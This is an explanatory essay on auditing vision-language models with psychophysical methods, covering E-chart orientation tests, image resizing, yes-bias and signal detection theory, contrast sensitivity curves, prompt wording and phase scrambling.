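# Auditing Vision-Language Models with the Stimuli of Psychophysics

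## Treating a vision-language model as the observer in an experiment

Psychophysics is the branch of experimental psychology that measures perception by changing a stimulus in known steps and recording how an observer's answers change. Gustav Fechner named the field in 1860. Its methods need only stimuli and answers, which is the main reason they carry over to machines. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text, so a researcher can give it much the same trials as a person, with the model as the observer.

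An eye chart is a small psychophysical experiment. The letters shrink from row to row, and the optician asks the same question about each one. The chart has many letters because a single correct answer could be a lucky guess. The share of correct answers plotted against letter size forms a curve called the psychometric function, which falls from near 100% for big letters to the guessing rate for tiny ones. The threshold is the letter size at which the curve crosses an agreed level. For patients who don't read the Roman alphabet, another chart uses only the letter E, turned left, right, up or down, and the patient reports the direction.

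Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, gave the E chart to Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini through their consumer chat apps. In the default mode, overall accuracy ranged from 43.0% for Gemini to 97.0% for GPT. Claude scored 76.3%, but its accuracy depended on the direction of the letters. It got every E right on the chart where all of them pointed down and every E wrong on the chart where all of them pointed up, mostly reporting "down". Consistent answers were also not necessarily accurate. Gemini, the least accurate of the four, gave all the letters the same label on 96% of the charts with a single direction.

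### How an image becomes an answer

A failure like Claude's could arise at several points between the upload and the reply.

Software often shrinks an image before the model receives it. According to Anthropic's *Vision* documentation, Claude models older than version 4.7 accept at most 1,568 pixels on the long side and 1,568 patches in total, so 1920×1080 and 3840×2160 screenshots are both reduced to 1456×819. A letter 12 pixels tall in the larger screenshot is then under 5 pixels tall. Newer Claude models take the smaller screenshot at full size and reduce the larger one to 2576×1449. In OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6000×6000 image has 35,344 patches at original detail, which is over the limit, and 2,500 at the "high" setting. According to Google's *Vision understanding* page, the developer picks a budget of 70 to 1,120 visual tokens per image, which determines how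 far the image shrinks. An experimenter who draws one-pixel lines without checking these limits may end up measuring the effects of resizing.

Next, the vision encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. *Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) traces the steps for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model from Alibaba. A 224×224 image becomes a 16×16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, and each patch becomes a vector of 1,280 numbers. After 32 layers of processing, a merger pools every 2×2 block of patches into one visual token, leaving 64 tokens for the whole image. A language model takes these tokens and the words of the question as input and generates the answer. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes the same three parts (encoder, merger and language model), plus a route that carries features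 from three levels of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model.

Models differ in how finely they divide an image. By the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025), an 896×896 image yields 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in the newer Qwen3-VL, so each token covers a square 28 pixels wide in the first and 32 in the second. More tokens improve accuracy on some questions but not others. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 open models at many image sizes. In about 31% of the pairings of a question with a model series, accuracy averaged below 20% over all the sizes.

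Some detail is partly lost inside the encoder. Researchers check for this with a probe, a small statistical model trained to read one property from the internal vectors. Zhang and colleagues probed for the slant of a dotted surface, or how far it tilts away from the viewer. The probe scored 0.88 in the middle layers and 0.77 in the last one, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

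The merger, or connector, may also lose visual detail, though the evidence is mixed. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) listed each image's nearest neighbours among the vectors before and after this step. Roughly half the neighbours changed in two models, and nearly 90% changed in Qwen2.5-VL. But Qwen's vectors were better after the merger for finding other pictures of the same bird species, so a change in neighbours need not mean lost detail. More convincingly, they trained a network to rebuild each patch's original vector from the connector's output, and found that poor reconstruction in the regions relevant to a question predicted difficulty answering it.

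The language model can also fail to use the visual information it receives. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked two open models about the colour, material and shape of objects in over 6,000 photographs and probed the models' internal vectors whenever an answer was wrong. They estimate that the evidence for the right answer was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. Both models are small and well behind current ones, and colour is an easy property to encode, so the percentages may not hold for other models or properties. But *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), which covers six VLMs, reports the same pattern for one class of images, where a probe on the encoder usually detects an alteration but the model's answer hardly ever changes.

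*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns that differences in what a probe can decode from one layer to the next do not amount to lost information. If correcting for a model's preferred answers closes the gap between the probe's results and the model's answers, the gap was not evidence of a deeper failure. It does seem safe to conclude that a wrong answer alone doesn't identify the stage that produced it.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

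A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and the score is the share a model gets right. In a manipulation, the experimenter changes one property of the image, holds the rest as steady as possible and records what happens to the answers, to find out what they depend on. Suppose a model correctly names 90% of the animals in a set of photographs. It could get the same score by relying on outlines, on fur or on the grass in the background. Removing the grass and testing the model again would help show whether it relies on the background. *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox of psychological experiments for neural networks, is based on the argument that a network can match human responses on a benchmark while identifying objects in a qualitatively different way.

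Details that a benchmark isn't meant to test can also change its scores. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) examines questions about points marked on an image and reports that changing the marker's design or the strength of the JPEG compression was enough to reorder the ranking of models. Benchmark reports also often omit the human accuracy needed to interpret a model's score. Of the 101 reports that *HumanVQA* (2026) counts, 47 include it.

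*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) shows how much we can learn by manipulating an image. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, fins at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer. Explanations of the figure are all over the web, so a model that picks the "longer" line may be repeating a textbook answer. Watanabe drew 300 new images of 25 illusions, each in three forms: the illusion, a reversed version and a control image without the elements that cause the illusion. For figures with two sides, like the Müller-Lyer lines, the reversed version favours the opposite side. An answer that comes from the fins should therefore switch sides with them, while one that comes from a bias towards the word "top" should stay the same.

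Among answers that name a side, the score for these two-sided figures is the share that pick the side the illusion predicts, so 0.5 means the fins made no difference. Claude Sonnet 5.5 with reasoning scored 0.85 even when the prompt stated the true answer. Claude Haiku 5.5 without reasoning scored 0.55, but in a raw count over all 25 figures it gave the illusion answer 71% of the time. Without the reversed images, that 71% would have been mistaken for human-like perception.

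In the Kanizsa figure, discs with inward-facing notches make people see a triangle that isn't there. In the control images the notches face outward and people see no triangle, but the models reported one in 90 to 100% of calls, evidently because they recognised the Kanizsa figure.

### From human observers to VLMs

Most of the manipulations come from experiments on people. Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade showed in 1980 that people find a target with one distinctive feature, such as a red letter among black ones, in about the same time however many items are displayed, but take longer with each added item when only a combination of features distinguishes the target. Until about 2025, researchers applied these manipulations mostly to image classifiers, networks that sort a photograph into one of a fixed list of categories. When shown images that combined the shape of one object with the texture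 of another, many classifiers identified the object by its texture. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compared 52 models with 90 people. Such comparisons were easy to get wrong. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, found that a published difference in object recognition disappeared once they made the conditions more equal for humans and machines.

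An experimenter can give a VLM the same instructions as a human participant, whereas a classifier only assigns images to categories. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) showed models patterns at many levels of contrast, asked whether each pattern was visible, and fitted a curve to the share of yes answers, as in experiments with people. Studies of this kind became more common in 2026. *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding* (2026) uses a method that the psychologist S. S. Stevens devised to measure how judged size increases with actual size. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, tested frontier models on search displays. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, built seven kinds of image in which two or more cues support different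 answers, and showed them to both models and people.

### Where a model differs from a human observer

A vision-language model (VLM) has no viewing distance because it receives an image as pixels. In the human experiment of *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026), observers sat in a dark room 1.2 metres from a calibrated display, and that distance determined how large each image was on the retina. For a VLM, the nearest equivalent is a feature's size in pixels after resizing, or its size relative to a patch, but retinal size doesn't convert exactly to either. A VLM also can't get a closer view unless the software around it crops the image and sends it again.

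A VLM also has no exposure time, because the whole image stays available for as long as it generates text. In the 2021 comparison with classifiers, people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then a burst of noise, which limited the later, feedback-driven stages of human vision. A VLM has no reaction time in the human sense, so Wick counted the tokens a model used for reasoning. For GPT-5.5, the count rose as the harder displays got more crowded, much as human search times do. The measure is of little use for a model like Claude Opus 4.8, which decides for itself how long to reason and typically used about five tokens on a trial while still getting nearly all of these displays right.

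Language is probably the difference that most complicates interpretation. A person in a laboratory can press a key or turn a knob until two things match, but a VLM has to answer in words, and it produces some words more readily than others. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B for the slant of 400 surfaces, it used only three different numbers, one of them 208 times. Yet a simple linear readout of the visual tokens entering the language model followed the true slant fairly well (0.83 on the scale above). The wording of the question matters too. In Watanabe's experiment, Sonnet without reasoning gave the illusion answer in 0.4% of cases when asked which line *is* longer. When asked which line *looks* longer, it gave that answer in 89%, even with the truth stated in the prompt. That could be something like perception or a learned account of what people say about such figures, and Watanabe's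 data can't distinguish the two.

### The order of an audit

An audit applies these methods to a particular model, usually because somebody plans to rely on it. It goes roughly as follows.

1. Choose the question. "Does it see well?" is too loose. "Does it tell an upward E from a downward one?" has an answer that could come out badly. This is also the time to settle the wording, the model version and the route of access. With the same detailed prompt, Claude read 98.6% of the Es correctly through the programming interface and 71.7% through the chat app in its default mode, and nearly all of the gap came from the upward chart. Wasif and colleagues did not log exact model versions in every session, so some of their differences may come from updates.

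2. Build the stimuli. New drawings are better than famous figures. Properties that shouldn't matter, such as position and colour, need to vary so that they can't give the answer away. Gavrikov and colleagues had every object class appear equally often in every cue, used an image size that all their models accept natively, and put each image in a separate chat.

3. Run controls. A control image lacks the feature under test, and an answer that survives its removal came from somewhere else. It also helps to show that the model could have succeeded. Watanabe included lines with a real 10% difference in length, among other such checks, and the models picked the larger side in 77 to 100% of calls. Wick blurred crowded displays to find out whether GPT-5.5 was spending its effort on searching or on making out small letters. It was mostly searching.

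4. Compare with people, on the same images and with the same question. Gavrikov and colleagues collected ten human answers per image. When an image blended the coarse layout of one object with the fine detail of another, people named the coarse one 79.5% of the time and Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, 44.1%. Watanabe collected no human data and took the expected direction of each illusion from the literature, which is cheaper and leaves open whether these particular drawings fool anyone. An audit that asks only whether a model is reliable can manage with an answer key. A claim that it sees as people do cannot.

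5. Test the agent's actions. An agent is a model that acts on what an image shows, by clicking, typing or moving a robot, and a correct description doesn't guarantee a correct click. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide explains that Claude gives positions in the resized image. If a 1920×1080 screenshot has shrunk to 1456×819, a button that Claude places 1,000 pixels from the left edge is really about 1,319 pixels from it. Software that skips the conversion will miss by more than 300 pixels, and a log that records only the missed click will make that look like bad eyesight.

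## Asking the question and measuring a threshold

Two common ways to test whether an observer can see something are yes/no questions and forced-choice questions. In a yes/no question, the observer is shown one image and reports whether the thing is there. In a forced-choice question, the observer is shown two images and reports which one contains it.

To find the faintest stripes a model can detect, a researcher might show it grey squares with fainter and fainter stripes and ask "Is there a pattern?" A model that always answers yes will be right every time, so it looks extremely sensitive. If the researcher instead shows it two squares and asks which one has stripes, the model can't score well by always answering yes. When it can't detect the stripes, it has to guess and will be right about half the time.

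Many VLMs are biased towards answering yes. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023. On three benchmarks where yes was the right answer half the time, the model answered yes to 86%, 92% and 95% of the questions. *VaPR* (2025) reports the same bias in versions of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 open models whether two photographs showed the same individual animal. Seventeen were biased towards yes, and their bias grew as the pairs got harder. These studies don't cover the leading proprietary models, so an auditor has to measure the bias in the model under test.

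### Separating sensitivity from bias

Signal detection theory, a standard tool of psychophysics since the 1960s, separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from how readily it answers yes. It assumes that each image produces internal evidence, which varies from trial to trial, and that the observer answers yes whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. Images with a pattern produce more evidence on average than images without one, but the two ranges overlap, so any cut-off leads to some mistakes. A yes is called a hit if the image has the pattern and a false alarm if it doesn't.

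Two numbers then describe the observer:

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The sensitivity d' (read "d-prime") is the distance between the average evidence with and without the pattern, and it is 0 for an observer that can't tell the two apart. The criterion c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. It is negative if the observer leans towards yes and positive if it leans towards no.

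Suppose one model has 90% hits and 60% false alarms, and another has 60% hits and 10% false alarms. The first detects more of the patterns, but its d' is 1.28 − 0.25, or about 1.03, while the second has a d' of 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.53. Their criteria are −0.77 and +0.51. On a test with only patterned images, the first model would score 90% and the second 60%. With equal numbers of patterned and blank images, they would score 65% and 75%. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) describes the same problem in photographs of damaged buildings. If a benchmark contains many unsafe buildings, a bias towards "unsafe" can raise accuracy while the model gets no better, or even worse, at telling safe from unsafe.

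Even when yes and no are correct equally often, a strong lean toward either answer lowers accuracy. In one condition of the animal experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a higher average d' than the much larger InternVL3.5-30B (0.66 against 0.57) but a lower accuracy (55.9% against 61.2%). Figures from Chan and colleagues allow a similar comparison within one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. On MME, a benchmark that mostly tests knowledge, it got 79.0% of questions right and answered yes to 42.3%. On SugarCrepe, which tests whether a model detects small changes to a caption, it got 57.5% right and answered yes to 92.0%. If every reply was a yes or a no, it had 71% hits and 13% false alarms on MME, and 99.6% hits and 84.5% false alarms on SugarCrepe. These rates give a d' of about 1.7 on MME and 1.6 on SugarCrepe, so most of the 21-point difference in accuracy comes from the criterion. The SugarCrepe d' is rough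 because it depends on about four misses in 910 trials.

With no misses, z(hits) would be infinite. A common correction, which *New approaches to the single-interval adjustment matrix yes-no task* uses on a hearing test, adds 0.5 to the number of yes answers and 1 to the number of trials. Ten hits in ten trials then become 10.5 out of 11, or 95.5%.

In theory, a change that affects only the willingness to answer yes should move the criterion, c, but not d'. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this by asking language models whether an AI had written a text, while raising the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80%. In the 14 comparisons where the model wasn't already giving nearly everything the same answer, the criterion moved reliably in all 14 and d' in three. These tasks used only text, but I see no obvious reason why image tasks would differ. The criterion therefore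 depends on the prompt as well as the model, so an auditor who changes the prompt has to measure it again.

### From answers to a threshold

A single d' describes one strength of stimulus. A threshold needs a whole psychometric function, here the share of yes answers at each strength. A popular curve for it is the Weibull function:

P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/a)^b)

In this formula, c is the contrast of the pattern (the criterion is also written c by convention), a sets the curve's position along the contrast axis, and b sets its steepness. With a = 0.10 and b = 2, the curve reaches 50% at a contrast of 0.083. Contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold, so here it is 12.

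This function is zero at zero contrast, so the model never answers yes to a blank image. Suppose its detection is unchanged, but it also answers yes to 30% of the images in which it detects nothing. The curve becomes 0.30 + 0.70 × P(c) and crosses 50% at a contrast of 0.058. The apparent sensitivity rises from 12 to 17, although the model detects nothing more than before. If the model answered yes to more than half of the blank images, the curve would never cross 50%.

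Researchers who test people and animals often account for this in the curve they fit. *Spectral-temporal processing of naturalistic sounds in monkeys and humans* uses a Weibull function. The false-alarm rate sets the bottom of the curve, and the lapse rate, which measures misses of stimuli that should be easy, sets the top. The threshold is halfway between the bottom and the top. In the example, the halfway point is 65%, and the threshold returns to 0.083.

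That correction treats false alarms as random guesses. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) treats them as part of the evidence and defines the threshold as the contrast at which d' reaches 1. Here d' is z(yes at that contrast) − z(yes at zero contrast). Three observers with the same sensitivity might have false-alarm rates of 2.5%, 10% and 40%. They would say yes to a pattern at this threshold on about 17%, 39% and 77% of trials, so a fixed 50% rule would wrongly give them three different thresholds. Both corrections need blank trials, so a yes/no experiment run without them can't be corrected afterwards.

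In a forced-choice experiment, the share of correct answers runs from 50% to 100%, so the threshold is usually set at 75%. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) applies this rule to an image model that compared pairs of charts showing correlations of different strengths. It refits the human data the same way so that the model and human results are comparable. For an unbiased observer, 75% correct corresponds to a d' of about 0.95.

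Forced choice needs more trials than yes/no questions because so many correct answers are lucky guesses. *Are you sure?*, on human vision tests, estimates that it needs roughly twice as many. Some bias can also remain, since a model may prefer the first image or the one on the left. Suppose a model is right on 95% of trials when the pattern is on the left and 55% when it is on the right. Its accuracy is 75%, but a calculation that allows for the preference gives a d' of 1.25 instead of 0.95. Position bias usually makes a model look worse than it is, whereas a bias towards answering yes makes it look better. I think underestimating a model is the more acceptable error in an audit.

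### The contrast sensitivity of eight open models

*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* applies the yes/no method to VLMs to measure how their contrast sensitivity varies with spatial frequency. In people, sensitivity is highest at around 4 to 6 cycles (pairs of light and dark bands) per degree of visual angle and falls off at lower and higher frequencies. The falloff at higher frequencies is why the small print on a billboard disappears as the viewer moves away.

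The researchers generated random noise and filtered it to a narrow band of frequencies, so that each 256×256 image contained blobs or grain of roughly one size. The bands went up to 32 cycles per degree. Within each band they used 160 contrasts from 0 to 0.8 and 25 prompts. Ten prompts varied the noun in "Is there a pattern on the image?", ten added an adjective such as "visible" or "detectable", and five changed the word order. They used ten noise images for every combination of frequency, contrast and prompt, for a total of 40,000 questions per frequency for each model. They fitted a Weibull function to the share of yes answers, took the contrast at which it reached 50% as the threshold, and averaged the resulting curves over the prompts.

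They compared each model's average curve with a standard model of human contrast sensitivity. The correlation measures whether the two curves rise and fall in the same places. The root-mean-square error measures how far apart the curves are in absolute terms.

| Model | Correlation with the human curve | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.86 | 131.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.84 | 131.6 |
| Magma-8B | 0.76 | 131.2 |
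| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.69 | 125.2 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.59 | 125.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.54 | 109.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.37 | 126.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.31 | 130.6 |

No model matched both the shape and the height of the human curve, and the three with the best shapes had the three largest errors. Sensitivity was mostly too low at low frequencies, and in some models it was too high at high frequencies. Model size was a poor predictor of shape, since the 3B Qwen model had the most human-like shape and the 7B Qwen model had the least. All eight models are small and well behind current ones, so the method matters more today than the values.

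The biggest weakness of the method is the yes/no question. LLaVA-1.5-7B came closest to human sensitivity, and its answers changed relatively little with the wording. But the same model answered yes to 86 to 95% of the questions on three balanced benchmarks. A strong bias towards yes would lower its apparent thresholds and also make its answers look stable. I can't tell whether that happened here, because the researchers report no false-alarm rates and their Weibull function has no term for them, even though the contrasts start at zero and so include the blank trials needed to measure them.

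They also tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, which match images with captions and don't answer questions. For each image, they checked whether it was closer to a description like "an image with a pattern" or to one like "a flat image". The curves were higher and flatter than those of the VLMs. That could mean that the VLMs lose contrast information, or that they keep it but tend not to report it. But the comparison also changes the models and the task, so it's weak evidence for either explanation.

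### How much the wording matters

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) show the effect of wording most clearly in *Contrast Sensitivity Function of Multimodal Vision-Language Models*, an earlier version of the study with four models. When they averaged each model's curves over all 25 prompts before comparing the result with the human curve, the correlation was 0.85 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 0.70 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. When they compared each prompt's curve with the human curve separately and then averaged the correlations, the average was −0.24 for both models.

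So averaging across prompts gave a human-like curve, although the typical prompt did not. This may be because sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold, so a few prompts with very low thresholds can dominate the average. For example, thresholds of 0.005 and 0.1 give sensitivities of 200 and 10, and their average of 105 is close to neither. The 0.86 in the later study is also a correlation for an averaged curve, so I would not conclude much from it without the results for each prompt.

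Some of the prompts also differ in meaning. The images are filtered random noise, so an observer who sees the noise clearly could reasonably answer yes to "Is there a noise on the image?" and no to "Is there a motif on the image?" When the threshold changes between these prompts, the model may simply be distinguishing noise from motifs. In the later study, the InternVL2.5 models depended most on wording, and it's hard to know how much of that was instability and how much was sensitivity to what the words mean.

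### The assumed viewing distance

To compare models with people, the researchers had to convert pixels into degrees of visual angle. They assumed 64 pixels per degree, which is typical for a person viewing a modern display and makes each image 4 degrees wide. At one cycle per degree, each cycle is then 64 pixels long, and at the human peak of 4 to 6 cycles per degree, each cycle is about 11 to 16 pixels long.

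The conversion is a reasonable convention, but no property of the models determines the number of pixels per degree. Assuming 32 pixels per degree would have halved the frequencies on every model's curve for the same answers, left the human curve unchanged, and changed the correlations. Resizing also shifts the curve. Enlarging a 256-pixel image to 336 pixels, for example, turns a 16-pixel cycle into a 21-pixel one. An audit can give frequencies in pixels per cycle after resizing and use degrees only for the comparison with people, where it would help to report the correlation for several assumed viewing distances.

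### Do the curves predict anything?

The researchers also checked whether the curves mattered for ordinary photographs. They tested InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten easily recognised classes. In one test they weakened a single band of frequencies in each photograph, and in the other they added random noise limited to a single band, much as vision scientists do in critical-band masking. They adjusted the strength so that the total change in pixel values was the same for every band.

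In both tests, accuracy fell most at the frequencies where the model's contrast sensitivity was highest. Added noise reduced accuracy more than filtering did, and the more sensitive of the two models lost more accuracy. The match between sensitivity and accuracy loss is the best evidence that the curves measure something about vision, because a general tendency to answer yes would not explain why noise in one frequency band reduces recognition more than noise in another.

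But two models from one family are weak evidence, and the researchers chose them because both have a peak at intermediate frequencies. If those frequencies carry most of the information about what an object is, removing them would hurt any observer, whatever its contrast sensitivity. Photographs also contain much more energy at low frequencies than at high ones, so an equal change in pixel values removes a smaller share of the coarse structure than of the fine detail. A better test would include models whose curves peak at different frequencies and check whether each model is hurt most by removing the frequencies near its own peak.

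Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, reports newer results from a task where answering yes doesn't help. Chen asked 14 VLMs, including recent ones from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, to name the object in greyscale photographs at eight levels of blur, which removes high frequencies. Seven of the models lost about as much accuracy as people did. At a blur equivalent to 20/165 vision, where a viewer has to stand at 20 feet to see what a person with normal sight sees from 165, Gemini 3.8 Flash named 61% of the objects and people named 59%. When Chen sent the sharp photograph and told Gemini that its eyesight was this poor, it still named 98 to 99%. For this kind of question, then, describing a change in the prompt is no substitute for changing the image.

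### Choosing the trials and settings

**Number of trials.** Each trial with a person takes time, so researchers use adaptive procedures that choose each contrast based on the answers so far. Lesmes and colleagues needed about 25 yes/no trials to estimate a threshold with a typical error of 25 to 40%. Trials with a model are quick enough to run more. When the yes rate at one contrast is near 50%, its standard error is 16 percentage points with ten images and 5 with 100. I would start with 100 new images at each of eight to ten contrasts around the expected threshold, plus at least 100 blank ones.

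The contrasts should be closer together at the low end. In the Valencia experiment, about 140 of the 160 contrasts were above 0.1, while the adjacent contrasts 0.005 and 0.010 correspond to sensitivities of 200 and 100. An ordinary image file also has only 256 grey levels, so one step near mid-grey is a contrast of almost 1%, and rounding distorts fainter patterns.

Twenty-five questions about one image are not 25 independent trials. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives examples from text benchmarks with related questions, where standard errors that account for the grouping are up to three times as large as those that ignore it. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having a ninth of the data. *Position* (2025) advises against the usual normal-curve error bars when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.

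**Prompt variants.** A few prompts that ask the same thing are more useful than 25 loose synonyms. The report should give the threshold and false-alarm rate for each prompt, because an average can hide differences between them. Reversing the question helps reveal bias. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) pairs "Are the two targets the same?" with "Are the two targets different?", and a model that answers yes to both about one image shows a bias toward yes. Asking an open question also helps. *Tinted Frames* (2026) counts the cases in which a model answers an open question correctly but fails the same question in yes/no or multiple-choice form. Poor perception is unlikely to explain these failures.

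Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, reversed the order of the answer options for seven VLMs. This changed 3.5 to 36% of the answers on most datasets and 30 to 45% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions. Averaging over rotations of the list reduced these changes but didn't always improve accuracy. The effect of order varies a lot between models. In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026), LLaVA models always did best when the right answer came first, while Qwen models showed this pattern much less.

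For two images, the simplest remedy is to ask in both orders. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, add the model's log-odds for an image across the two orders. If the evidence for image A is e and the bonus for coming first is b, the log-odds for A are e + b when it comes first and e − b when it comes second. The bonus cancels in the sum, which is 2e. They used Qwen3-VL-8B to pick the best of eight generated images by comparing them in pairs. With one order per pair, shuffling the images changed the winner in 48% of groups. With their full method, which uses both orders, shuffling never changed the winner.

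**Sampling temperature.** Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At zero, a model gives much the same answer every time it gets the same image and prompt, so repeats add almost no information and the variation has to come from new images. At a temperature of 1, repeats show how the model's answers to that image are distributed. Watanabe asked each question 16 times at this setting, in three paraphrases. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) describes an experiment that used the same image in every trial, also at a temperature of 1. Repeating the question in such an experiment can't show whether the result holds for a different drawing.

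If the model exposes the probabilities of its answer words, it is better to read the probability of "yes" directly than to estimate it from repeated calls. Otherwise, I would use many images at a low temperature and repeat a small share of the calls at the setting the deployed system uses.

**Image resolution.** All images in an experiment should reach the encoder at the same size. Zhang limited images for the Qwen models to the equivalent of 448×448 pixels, which keeps large images from getting extra detail but leaves small ones unchanged. A threshold experiment needs an exact size, preferably one the model accepts without resizing. Files should be in a lossless format such as PNG, because JPEG compression tends to discard the faint, fine patterns that determine the threshold.

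## How phase scrambling tests reliance on layout

Phase scrambling turns a photograph into a cloudy pattern with the same mix of coarse and fine detail but no recognisable objects. Researchers use it to find out how much an observer's answer depends on where things are in the image.

Phase scrambling relies on the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of striped patterns. Each pattern has a direction, a spatial frequency (how finely its light and dark bands alternate), an amplitude (how strong the stripes are) and a phase (where the bands are positioned). Changing the phase slides the stripes sideways without making them stronger or weaker. An edge appears where many patterns go from dark to light at the same place, so sliding each pattern by a random amount destroys the edge.

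*The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (Yıldırım, 2026) starts from a 1981 demonstration in which Alan Oppenheim and Jae Lim combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The result looked like the image that supplied the phases. VLMs respond to such hybrids much as people do. When Gavrikov and colleagues tested four models, at least 99.4% of each model's answers matched the image that supplied the phases, compared with 97.4% of people's answers.

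### The procedure

Scrambling takes four steps.

1. Apply the Fourier transform. It gives a complex number for each striped pattern, whose length is the amplitude and whose angle is the phase.
2. Add a random angle to each phase.
3. Apply the inverse transform to get pixels again.
4. Restore the brightness and contrast of the original.

If A is the amplitude and φ the phase of the pattern with u cycles across the image and v cycles down it, the second step is:

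A(u,v) e^(iφ(u,v)) → A(u,v) e^(i[φ(u,v) + θ(u,v)]), with θ(−u,−v) = −θ(u,v)

The condition on the random angle θ is needed because the transform lists almost every pattern twice, at (u,v) and (−u,−v), with opposite phases. If the phases stay opposite, the imaginary parts cancel and the pixels are real numbers. An easy way to get suitable angles is to take them from the Fourier transform of an image of random noise, as *Measuring Stimulus-Evoked Neurophysiological Differentiation in Distinct Populations of Neurons* does for films shown to mice. The entry at (0,0) holds the average brightness, so its angle should be zero. Otherwise, the scrambled image may have a negative average.

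Some researchers randomise the phases and keep only the real part of the result. *Top-down perceptual inference shaping the activity of early visual cortex* describes its scrambling this way. If the phases in each pair are opposite, taking the real part removes only rounding errors. Otherwise, it weakens each pattern by a different random amount, so the scrambled image no longer has the original amplitudes.

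A row of four pixels can illustrate the whole procedure. The row [4, 0, 0, 0] is a single bright pixel on black. Its Fourier transform is [4, 4, 4, 4], so every amplitude is 4 and every phase is zero. The first entry is the sum of the pixels, and the second and fourth are the mirrored pair. Changing the phase of the second entry to 90° and the fourth to −90° gives [4, 4i, 4, −4i], whose inverse transform is [2, −2, 2, 2]. The amplitudes are still 4, the average is still 1 and the contrast is the same, but the row no longer has a single bright pixel.

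The new row also contains a −2, which is darker than black, so an ordinary image file can't store it. Software that clips the value to zero produces [2, 0, 2, 2], whose amplitudes are 6, 2, 2 and 2. Clipping raises the average brightness by half and halves the strength of every striped pattern, so the scrambled row no longer matches the original's amplitudes.

It is better to lower the contrast until every pixel value fits the allowed range. Dividing each pixel's distance from the average by three turns the scrambled row, [2, −2, 2, 2], into [1.33, 0, 1.33, 1.33] and the original into [2, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67], so the two rows again have equal amplitudes. Gavrikov and colleagues instead stretch each colour channel of their hybrids so that its lowest value becomes the minimum and its highest the maximum. On a scale from 0 to 4, that would turn the scrambled row into [4, 0, 4, 4] and triple its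 average. The change probably matters little when testing which of two objects a model names, but it matters more when the scrambled image is supposed to be a matched control.

Scrambling also changes the distribution of pixel values. A photograph may have large areas of near-black and near-white, while its scrambled version has mostly mid-greys. An observer could tell the two apart from this alone. To address this, *Efficient coding of natural images in the mouse visual cortex* reports training some mice on images with matched brightness histograms. Matching the histogram slightly changes the amplitudes, so some iterative methods aim to preserve both the histogram and the amplitudes. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) describes one for sound signals.

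### Colour, edges and partial scrambling

A colour image has a red, a green and a blue channel, each with its own phases. Galerne, Gousseau and Morel (2011), in *Micro-Texture Synthesis by Phase Randomization*, add the same random angles to the phases of all three, so that matching stripes in the three channels shift by the same amount. Separate random angles would shift them by different amounts and produce colours that the photograph never had. Replacing the phases of all three channels with one random set is also a mistake, because it removes the original offsets between the channels.

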